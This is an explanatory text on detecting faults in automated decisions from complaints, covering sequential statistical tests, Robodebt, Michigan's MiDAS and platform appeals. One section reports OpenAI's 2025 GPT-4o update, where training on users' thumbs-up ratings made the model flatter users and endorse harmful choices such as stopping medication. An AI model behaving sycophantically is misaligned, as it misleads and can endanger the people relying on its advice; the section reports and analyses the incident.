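### Testing after every complaint

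A lender could check these comparisons once a year, but a fault might then harm people for months before anyone looked. Checking after every complaint raises the risk of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm can be wrong at each check, and with enough checks it will eventually flag a harmless system.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, designed a method that avoids this. Somebody collects complaints about one system as they arrive and knows μ⁰, each group's share of everyone subject to the system. The unknown is μ, the group's share of complaints in the long run. For every group, the method tests the hypothesis

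μ ≤ βμ⁰ against the alternative μ > βμ⁰

where β is the over-representation that the collector is willing to tolerate. Groups can overlap, so one complainant may count as a woman, as someone over 60 and as a woman over 60. If complaints arrive independently of one another, the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group is at most α, however long the test runs.

The version that did best overall works like a series of bets against the hypothesis. An imaginary gambler starts with €1 for each group and bets that the next complaint will come from that group. After each complaint,

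new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(x − βμ⁰))

where x is 1 if the complainant belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and an algorithm adjusts it using earlier complaints.

For applicants over 60, suppose μ⁰ is 10%, β is 2 and, for simplicity, λ is fixed at 0.5. Each complaint from this group then raises the gambler's wealth by 40%, and any other complaint lowers it by 10%. If people over 60 make exactly 20% of complaints, the gains and losses cancel out on average. Large growth in the gambler's wealth is therefore evidence against the hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that €1 ever grows to €K is at most 1 in K.

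With 29 groups and α at 10%, the method flags a group when its wealth reaches 29 ÷ 0.1 = €290. If half of all complaints come from people over 60, that group's wealth grows by 26% with every two complaints (1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26) and passes €290 after about 50 complaints. Watching ten times as many groups would raise that only to about 70 complaints.

The other version counts complaints. It flags a group when the group's complaints among the first t exceed

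tβμ⁰ + C√(2.07t × ln(n(2 + log₂t)² ÷ α))

where n is the number of groups. The first term is the most complaints the hypothesis would lead one to expect, and the second is a margin for chance. Setting C at ½ gives the full guarantee. A smaller value, √(βμ⁰(1 − βμ⁰)), gives quicker alarms, but the guarantee then holds only approximately and the collector should wait for a minimum number of complaints.

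### From complaints to harm

A flagged group makes too many complaints, which doesn't yet show that the system wrongs it more often. Its members may just complain more readily. Dai and colleagues handle this with an explicit assumption. Let ρ be the number of complaints for each wronged person in the whole population, and ρ_G the same figure for the group. Then

relative risk = (μ ÷ μ⁰) ÷ (ρ_G ÷ ρ)

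where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group complains at most b times as readily as average, a group flagged at β has a relative risk of at least β ÷ b. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the system wrongs its members at least 40% more often than average.

A second formula puts the group's actual error rate at no less than (β − F) ÷ (T − F). T is the complaint rate among wronged members of the group and F is the rate among its other members, each divided by the complaint rate of the whole population. In the opening example of a million decisions, 2% of people were wronged, 5% of those complained and nobody else did. The overall complaint rate was 0.1%, so T is 50 and F is 0. A group flagged at β = 1.5 would have an error rate of at least 3%. Working out T, however, requires a random audit to find how many wronged people stay silent.

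### Vaccine reports

The first experiment used reports to the US government's vaccine safety database. Covid-19 vaccines raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. Dai and colleagues ran their tests on the myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, using 29 groups defined by age and sex. They set α at 10% and β at 2, which assumes that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

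| Test | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Boys aged 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, approximate guarantee | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Counting, full guarantee | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |

The United States did not authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May, which helps explain the later dates for boys. With β at 3, the betting test still flagged the men after 80 reports, on 5 April. Studies identifying young men as the most affected group were published later.

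The speed is impressive, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that a database administrator could have known to look for myocarditis from doctors' case studies in early 2021. Even among unvaccinated people, myocarditis is more common in young men, so their over-representation in the reports can't by itself show that the vaccine was the cause.

### Mortgage refusals

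The mortgage experiment is closer to automated decisions. It used 183,000 refusals by three large American lenders in 2019 and counted an applicant as harmed if the lender refused her even though her debts were low relative to her income. Such a refusal isn't necessarily wrong, because lenders also consider credit history. The experiment used 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

No real complaints existed, so the researchers simulated three patterns of complaining. In the first, the healthier an applicant's finances, the more likely she was to complain, with probabilities from 10% to 90%. In the second, everyone who was refused complained. The third reversed the first, so the people with the weakest applications complained most. The table gives the average number of complaints before the betting test flagged its first group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets.

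| β | Strong applicants complain most | Everyone complains | Weak applicants complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

(In the slowest case, one of the 100 trials had not flagged any group after 40,000 complaints.)

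The groups that the betting test flagged did have a high rate of such refusals, even when the wrong people were complaining. The quick counting test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and weak applicants complaining most, it raised an alarm after 271 complaints, but the first group it flagged had a relative risk of only 1.05 on average.

Real applicants complain far less than the simulated ones. Americans appeal roughly 1% of denied marketplace insurance claims. If 1% of refused applicants had complained, the three lenders would have received 1,830 complaints in the year. On these averages, that is enough to raise an alarm at β = 1.2 or 1.4 under any of the patterns, but at β = 1.6 only if weak applicants complain most. Small groups take longer to flag than large ones with the same over-representation, so harm to minorities may take the longest to detect.

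The method also detects only harm that is unequal between groups. If the software wrongly refused 5% of every group, no group would stand out. This limits the method less than it seems, because groups can be defined by anything on record. Dai and colleagues give the example of grouping by batch of a medicine, and a lender could group by model version or data supplier.

### Faults that affect many groups, or that nobody expected

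Flagging each group separately wastes evidence when a fault affects many groups slightly. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) combines the gamblers' wealth across groups by averaging or multiplying it. In a simulation with 250 streams, multiplying detected a fault within about 50 rounds when three quarters of the streams were faulty. When only about 1% were faulty, it still hadn't detected one after 1,000 rounds. A test that gives half its weight to each method was nearly as fast as the better method in both situations.

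The combined test can detect a fault but can't identify which stream it is in. It also assumes a new observation from every stream in each round, so it suits a lender that audits a few files from every branch each week better than one that waits for complaints.

All these tests need someone to decide in advance what to watch. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) instead used software to find the topics in 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about the chatbot. Applied to the posts in sequence, the method detected a rise in posts about emotional attachment and therapy by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. Not all the posts are complaints, and without usage data, the study could show that the topic was growing but not how many users it affected.

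### Unequal willingness to complain

Suppose men and women each receive half of a lender's decisions, and the software wrongs women twice as often as men, but wronged women are half as likely to complain as wronged men. The two groups then make equal numbers of complaints, so comparing each group's share of complaints with its share of decisions will not reveal the difference.

The remedy is to audit random samples from each group, but the samples have to be large. If 3% of women's refusals and 1.5% of men's are wrong, auditing 400 of each would turn up about 12 errors for women and 6 for men, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Having an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 1,500 of each.

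Without an audit, the analyst can at least state how much more readily a group would have to complain to overturn the finding. The applicants over 60 were over-represented by a factor of 2.5, so the system wrongs them more often than average unless they complain at least 2.5 times as readily as the population as a whole.

How much people care also affects whether they complain. After GPT-5's release, at least 30.5% of the forum's main complaints involved emotional engagement, although OpenAI had reported that under 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues.

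### Publicity

Complaints surge when a system is in the news. The ChatGPT forum averaged 125 posts a day over three years and about 700 a day in the week after GPT-5 came out. A surge that affects every group equally doesn't change each group's share of complaints, but a newspaper story about older borrowers will bring in more complaints from older borrowers and raise their share.

When complaints rise, sorting them by the date of the decision helps to show whether the cause is a new fault or news coverage. If an update on 1 June caused a fault, complaints should cluster on decisions made after that date. News coverage also prompts people to complain about decisions made before the update.

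Counting upheld complaints separately also helps. If a news story raises monthly complaints from 100 to 300 and upheld ones from 60 to 90, most of the extra complaints are not upheld, but the story still brings forward 30 more people who were wronged.

### Duplicate and coordinated complaints

The sequential tests assume that complaints are independent, and duplicate complaints badly violate this assumption. In the betting example, 17 complaints in a row from people over 60 are enough to raise an alarm, because 1.4¹⁷ is more than 290, and one customer could send all 17 in an afternoon.

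Counting each decision once removes duplicate complaints, and checking that the decision exists removes invented ones. These checks don't remove complaints from an organised campaign by real customers, nor should they, as noyb's coordinated requests showed. The analyst can record which complaints came through the campaign, review a random sample of them, and run the test with and without the campaign's complaints.

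### Changes to the model

People often complain months after a decision, by which time the organisation may have replaced the software. Suppose a platform reverses 1% of its decisions, always two months later. It makes 100,000 decisions in January and 20,000 in March. In March it reverses 1,000 decisions from January. Dividing those reversals by the number of March decisions would suggest that at least 5% of decisions were wrong, although the platform reverses only 1%.

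The organisation should link each reversal to the decision it concerns and to the version of the software that made it. Dai and colleagues also allow the analyst to restart the tests when a new version of a chatbot comes out, so that years of reports about old versions don't hide a new fault. Every new test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the analyst has to divide the permitted error between the tests, for example 5% for the first and 2.5% for the second.

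### Missing denominators

If 300 complaints come from Hamburg and 100 from Bremen, the difference means little unless we know how many decisions the software made in each city. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that a company collecting complaints about its own system has this kind of information but may ignore what it finds. An outside body can put pressure on the company but usually sees only the complaints.

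The best way to learn how many decisions a system made is to require organisations to publish the counts by group and version. Without those counts, public statistics may be a substitute. For the vaccine experiment, the researchers found vaccination figures by age and by sex but not for both together, so they multiplied the two shares to estimate the combined figure. The drug-safety ratios are a last resort when neither source is available, because they don't require a denominator.

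The result also depends on whether a group's complaints are compared with its applications or its refusals. Suppose a group makes 10% of applications, receives 20% of refusals and files 20% of complaints. Its share of complaints is twice its share of applications but equal to its share of refusals. Comparing complaints with applications tests whether the software wrongly refuses a larger proportion of the group's applicants, while comparing them with refusals tests whether its refusals of the group are less accurate. A model that refuses the group too often could fail the first test and pass the second.

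### The minimum complaint record

Most of these remedies depend on facts that an organisation has to record when it makes the decision or receives the complaint. For the woman's car loan, a record like this might be enough.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | A random number | Removes duplicates and links the complaint to the file |
| Dates of decision and complaint | 3 March and 20 April | Separates new faults from publicity |
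| Model version and cut-off | Version 7.2, 600 points | Shows which software was responsible |
| Reason code | Debt in external database | Groups decisions made for the same reason |
| Ground of complaint | Debt belongs to someone else | Groups similar complaints |
| Channel | Lender's own form | Identifies campaigns and bulk claims |
| Outcome and reason for it | Overturned, wrong data | Separates errors from goodwill |
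| Group data, where lawful | Age band, sex, region | Reveals unequal harm |

The lender needs the group data and the first five fields, except the complaint date and ground, for every decision, including uncontested ones. Without them, it can't draw a random audit sample or calculate any group's share of decisions.

Beyond "upheld" or "rejected", the recorded outcome should show whether the original decision was wrong on the original evidence, whether new evidence changed the result, or whether the organisation gave way without deciding the complaint. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a workable model. Its project team linked 107 pieces of feedback on a medical scribe to investigation records and sorted the results into categories, including software fixes, cases in which the system had worked as designed but the clinician had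 expected something else, and problems that needed longer research.

Data on which groups people belong to is the hardest to collect. A lender usually knows an applicant's age, but the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and religion, and many people would not want to give it to a company that has just refused them. The EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only under narrow conditions. Where that permission doesn't apply, a lender could invite complainants to answer a voluntary survey held by an independent body, which would compare the groups and give the lender only totals. The body would need the same information about a random sample of all applicants, because a survey of complainants alone wouldn't show each group's share of applicants.

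## When complaints have revealed faulty systems, and when they have not

A complaint record is useful only if somebody acts on the pattern in it. In Australia and Michigan, anyone with access to the appeals could have seen the pattern, but the two governments responded very differently. In a third case, users' reactions helped cause the fault.

All three are cases of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the intent of the system's designers or the purpose of the rules it applies. One cause is a rule that misstates the law, so that software working exactly as written demands money people don't owe. Another is training a model on a poor proxy for its purpose, such as users' approval when the company wants good advice.

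### Averaging a year's income

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. The scheme became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the software worked from annual figures held by the tax office. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's annual employment income evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what she had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove that she had not under-reported. If she couldn't, it demanded the benefit back.

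Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights she then spends on benefits. The software spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in each. Under an invented rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100, she would appear to owe A$450 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

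Many benefit recipients have uneven earnings like hers. An expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The department knew about the problem before anyone complained. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and the two differed in just over 95% of cases, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of that inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, also advised that such debts might not be lawful. Officials responded by removing the references to averaging from the proposal. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the way income was assessed would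 not change.

### 431 rulings

By the end of 2016 the scheme was drawing heavy public criticism, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began to investigate. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 found that the scheme was operating within the law, and both departments cited the report for years to defend the scheme.

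People could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set a debt aside. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He directed the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records. Carney made four more such rulings that year, and other members reached similar conclusions. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 cases since 2016 in which the tribunal was not satisfied with a debt based on averaging, and 114 in which it accepted the method. The department therefore lost about 79% of these cases. The 114 decisions in its favour did not consider the relevant legal provisions.

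The scheme survived because each ruling affected only one person. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal would have moved the case to the second tier and made it public, but the department did not appeal against Carney's ruling, in which one of its own lawyers had found no error. The department also failed to mention the rulings to other applicants or tribunal members, according to the Attorney-General's Department summary, so each person had to win the same argument from the beginning. The Department of Social Services did start an appeal against a 2018 ruling, but dropped it after internal advice that the appeal would make the question of legality public.

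The Department of Human Services was supposed to report significant legal issues to a government office that coordinates legal services, but it reported none of the rulings. Australia's financial ombudsman, by contrast, must itself tell the regulators about a fault that affects more than one customer, so the company at fault cannot hide it from them.

Two women forced the government to act by taking their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first woman's debt five days after she filed, and in both cases government lawyers tried to avoid a ruling on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of the averaging process were unlawful. The minister learned of this five weeks later. On 19 November 2019 he announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaging. This was 32 months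 after Carney's first ruling and about five years after the department's own test.

The complaints about Robodebt revealed the fault but did not stop it, because the people who could see all the rulings were defending the scheme and its opponents could see only a few. The Royal Commission called it a systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression".

### What followed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-instance rulings with significant legal conclusions, and that departments alert their most senior officials to such rulings. It also recommended a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and a body able to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle (*Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt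 Scheme*).

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

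The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.8 billion. The Royal Commission put the actual savings at about A$406 million and the cost of running and winding back the scheme at A$971 million. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being pursued for debts under the scheme.

In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. Lawyers for the victims appealed against that settlement in 2024, after the Royal Commission's findings, and won a further A$475 million, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. That is an average of A$3,800 each.

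Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment, as in several of the British Post Office schemes. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individually assessed payments for mid-2028. Someone who received a false debt in 2016 and chooses an individual assessment will have waited about 12 years for payment.

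### Michigan's fraud findings

The US state of Michigan is a very rare case in which decisions that nobody appealed were reviewed. From October 2013, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify claimants who had obtained benefits by fraud. In many cases the software made the finding on its own. The state then took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not contested. Software alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. In the other 22,589 cases, the software had referred the claim to an investigator, and the agency still reversed 44%, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Involving an investigator seems to have reduced wrongful findings, although the two groups of cases may also have differed.

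| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Not appealed, decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Not appealed, referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All findings not appealed | 62,784 | 70% |

Appeals had settled only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. Those who appealed usually won. The state auditor found in February 2016 that appeals had confirmed fraud in only 8% of cases, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). An overturn rate is normally a poor guide to the error rate among uncontested decisions, but here the two rates were close because the software was wrong about almost everyone.

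A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to all the money. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that, in one batch, the agency said it made just 5% of its reversals because there had been no overpayment. Some of the other claimants had probably received too much through an honest mistake. The reversal still mattered a great deal to them, since a fraud finding brought a penalty on top of the repayment.

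Few people appealed, partly because the agency had not notified them properly. A second audit, in April 2016, found that many could not appeal in time as a result. Some took their stories to local journalists instead, and Congressman Sander Levin wrote to the governor asking for a review of about 60,000 cases (FOX 17, 2016). By May 2017 the state had stopped letting the software issue fraud findings, and employees investigated each case (Associated Press, 2017).

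Unlike Australia, Michigan had an auditor who could count the results of appeals and publish them. The 8% figure was damning. Australia's 431 rulings would also have been damning, but nobody outside the government could have counted them.

### Do complaint counts predict misconduct?

Regulators would like to know whether a company with many complaints is likely to be breaking the law. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began publishing complaints about financial companies in 2012. Comparing those complaints with the violations the bureau has found is a partly circular test, because the bureau has also used complaints to help decide which companies to examine.

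Suppose ten lenders break the law equally often, but one receives most of the complaints because it tells its customers how to complain. The bureau examines that lender, finds violations and fines it. A researcher would find that complaints had predicted enforcement, although the lender was no worse than the other nine.

A better test compares complaints with an outcome that the regulator did not choose. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) compared civilian allegations against Chicago police officers with payouts in civil rights lawsuits. The 1% of officers with the worst allegation records generated almost five times as many payouts as a typical officer. This is good evidence that repeated complaints can identify the worst offenders. However, lawsuits also depend on someone being willing to act, so the study provides little evidence about misconduct towards people who neither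 complain nor sue.

In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2020), Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, compared complaints with lists of known victims from consumer protection cases. He found that victims in areas with large minority populations were less likely to complain. A regulator that relies only on the number of complaints will therefore tend to overlook companies that target these areas.

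### A bad rule or a bad classifier?

Even when complaints point to a fault, they may not show what to repair. Appeals Centre Europe breaks down its rulings on social media posts by the policy involved, in a table that covers only cases in which it could review the content.

| Policy | Platform removed the post: overturned | Platform left the post up: overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |
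| Violence and crime | 60% of 20 | 75% of 183 |
| Adult nudity | 48% of 229 | 61% of 18 |
| Restricted goods | 65% of 100 | 0% of 19 |

For restricted goods, such as medicines or weapons, every mistake the centre found was a wrongful removal. That suggests the platforms enforce this policy too strictly, and a less sensitive filter might help. For hate speech, the centre found many posts wrongly removed and many wrongly left up. A less sensitive filter would wrongly remove fewer posts but leave up more hate speech, so the platforms need better judgement, perhaps in particular languages. Both conclusions are tentative, because some of the samples are tiny and users chose which posts to dispute.

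The centre also can't tell which part of the process failed. A platform may have left up a racist post because its classifier gave the post a low score, because a moderator misread it, or because an internal instruction was narrower than the published policy. The centre sees the post and the policy but not the score or the instruction.

A bad policy is harder still to detect this way, because the centre judges whether the platform followed its own rules and makes no general observations about policy in its decisions. If a platform's software perfectly applies an unreasonable policy, the centre will uphold every decision. Carney found the fault in Robodebt because he compared its method with the statute. A reviewer who had checked only whether the software had done the division correctly would have upheld almost every debt.

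### When users liked the fault

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It does not say how much each change contributed.

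The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

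OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other information, over that weekend, so feedback also helped to expose the fault. The feedback differed in what people were reacting to. A user who presses thumbs-up after reading "That's a brilliant plan" is rating how one answer feels, while a user who complains that ChatGPT praised her decision to stop taking her medication has noticed a consequence. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that the answer had no problems.

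Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks it is risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That explanation does not rule out asking users again a month later, when they know how the advice turned out.

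### Faults nobody complains about

Complaints are good at revealing a fault when the person harmed can see that something happened, that it happened to her, and who did it. A suspended account and a letter demanding A$5,850 both meet these conditions. Other faults may do as much damage without producing any complaints.

| Fault | Example | Why complaints miss it | What could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
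| Pleasing error | A chatbot praises a bad business plan | The user is happy with the answer | Expert checks of random answers |
| People who never applied | Software shows a job advert mostly to men | Women don't know the job exists | Records of who saw the advert |
| Wrongful approval | A lender approves someone who can't afford the loan | She wanted the money | Repayment records |
| Diffuse harm | A pricing error costs two million customers €0.50 each | Nobody complains over €0.50 | An audit of the prices |

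Some of these people do complain eventually, and Britain's financial ombudsman has received tens of thousands of complaints about irresponsible lending. But a borrower who can't repay may take a year to realise that the lender should have refused her. Her complaint then comes far too late to serve as a warning about a model that approves thousands of loans a week.

Complaints also give a one-sided view of systems that can err in two directions. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 2,000 people and wrongly approves 2,000 others. If 10% of those wrongly refused complain and none of those wrongly approved do, the lender receives 200 complaints, all about refusals. Relaxing the approval threshold would reduce complaints but increase wrongful approvals.

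### Targets for fewer complaints

A manager with a target for fewer complaints can meet it by making fewer mistakes or by making it harder to complain, and the number of complaints alone won't show which happened. Making it harder to complain is usually cheaper. In the opening example, 20,000 people were wronged and 1,000 complained. A company that wants only 500 complaints could halve its errors, which might mean rebuilding the model. Or it could move the complaint form three pages deeper into its website, so that 2.5% of wronged people complain instead of 5%.

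Staff can also lower the number of complaints by recording them as enquiries, closing them when customers miss a short deadline, or paying persistent people to drop them. None of this requires bad intentions. A team trying to simplify its website may remove the complaint form because few people use it. Michigan's faulty notices kept appeals down, whether or not anyone intended that.

A safer target is the number of errors found in a random audit. If complaints and audited errors both fall, the system has probably improved. If complaints fall by half while audited errors stay the same, the company should check whether its complaint form has become harder to use. Rewarding staff for correcting decisions quickly also helps, because it gives them no reason to discourage complaints.

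### Who has to report a fault

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they happened. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Organisations that use such a system must tell its provider about serious incidents they identify.

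Most wrong decisions about credit or benefits don't harm anyone's health or property, so they count as serious incidents only if they breach EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. Discrimination would qualify, but refusing one person a loan because of someone else's debt might not. A lender that handles complaints one at a time may never notice that 300 of them together show discrimination.

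Robodebt did a great deal of harm, but it probably would not have triggered the duty to report under Article 73 of the AI Act. According to the Act's recitals, its definition of AI should not cover systems that only follow rules written by people, and dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule.

Article 73, like the right to an explanation, was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Commission plans to postpone the main rules for those systems, so its start date is uncertain too.

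The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess each year whether their services create systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and to take measures to reduce them. Under Article 35, one possible measure is carrying out dispute bodies' rulings. The DSA separately requires platforms to publish the share of rulings they carry out. The Commission and the national regulators also publish an annual report on these risks, and in March 2026 they invited Appeals Centre Europe to contribute to it.

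The centre sent them examples of hate speech disputes from three campaigning organisations. One of these, the Slovak association digiQ, had mostly reported posts in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. A regulator who sees these cases together can ask the platforms to test whether their filters work poorly in Slovak, which no single ruling would show.

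Hughes, in *Practical Considerations for Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement (ODS) under Article 21*, calls this a "regulatory feedback loop" and argues that it needs common definitions. If one body counts default decisions as overturned and another leaves them out, nobody can combine their figures. He also wants platforms and dispute bodies to use a shared reference number for each decision, such as the one the EU's public database of moderation decisions already assigns. When he wrote this, Hughes ran the administration of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. He has since become chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, so he knows the practical problems but also has a professional interest in how such bodies develop.

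### Should rulings retrain the model?

If reviewers keep correcting the same mistake, it seems sensible to retrain the model on their rulings. A ruling is often the best information available about a hard case, because someone has looked at evidence that the model never had. Retraining could also protect people who never complain. A platform that retrained its model on the Slovak rulings would remove similar posts without waiting for digiQ to report each one.

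But automatically training the model on rulings would repeat part of OpenAI's mistake. Many rulings, including most of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions in favour of complainants, are default decisions made without judging the merits. A model trained on these would learn that nearly all suspended accounts should have stayed open. Goodwill payments and settlements create the same problem.

Successful complainants also differ from everyone else. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants because they have only just started their jobs. Fifty appeal, show permanent contracts and win. Of those 50, 95% would repay a loan, compared with only 70% of the other 950. If a model learned from the 50 rulings to ignore short employment, it would approve all 1,000 applicants, and almost 290 of them would default. The lender would get no complaints about those approvals until the borrowers had trouble repaying.

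Sometimes the fault is outside the model. In the car-loan example, the model treated the debt correctly, but the debt belonged to someone else, so the error is in the database. When the woman wins her case, the lender should not retrain its model to treat debts as harmless. In Robodebt there was no model to retrain, and the remedy was to stop using the rule.

Anyone who can win many rulings could also influence a model that is automatically retrained on them. If a group of fraudsters learns which explanation gets accounts reopened, the retraining would also benefit every fraudster who resembles them.

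I think the best compromise is for a person to decide what caused each error before anyone uses the ruling. Wrong data should be corrected at the source, and a bad rule should go to whoever is responsible for the policy. Rulings that show a real error by the model can go into its training data, together with a random sample of uncontested decisions that includes approvals. The organisation should keep some rulings out of training and use them to test the new version. Otherwise the model may improve on the cases it was trained on but still make the same mistake with the next applicant.
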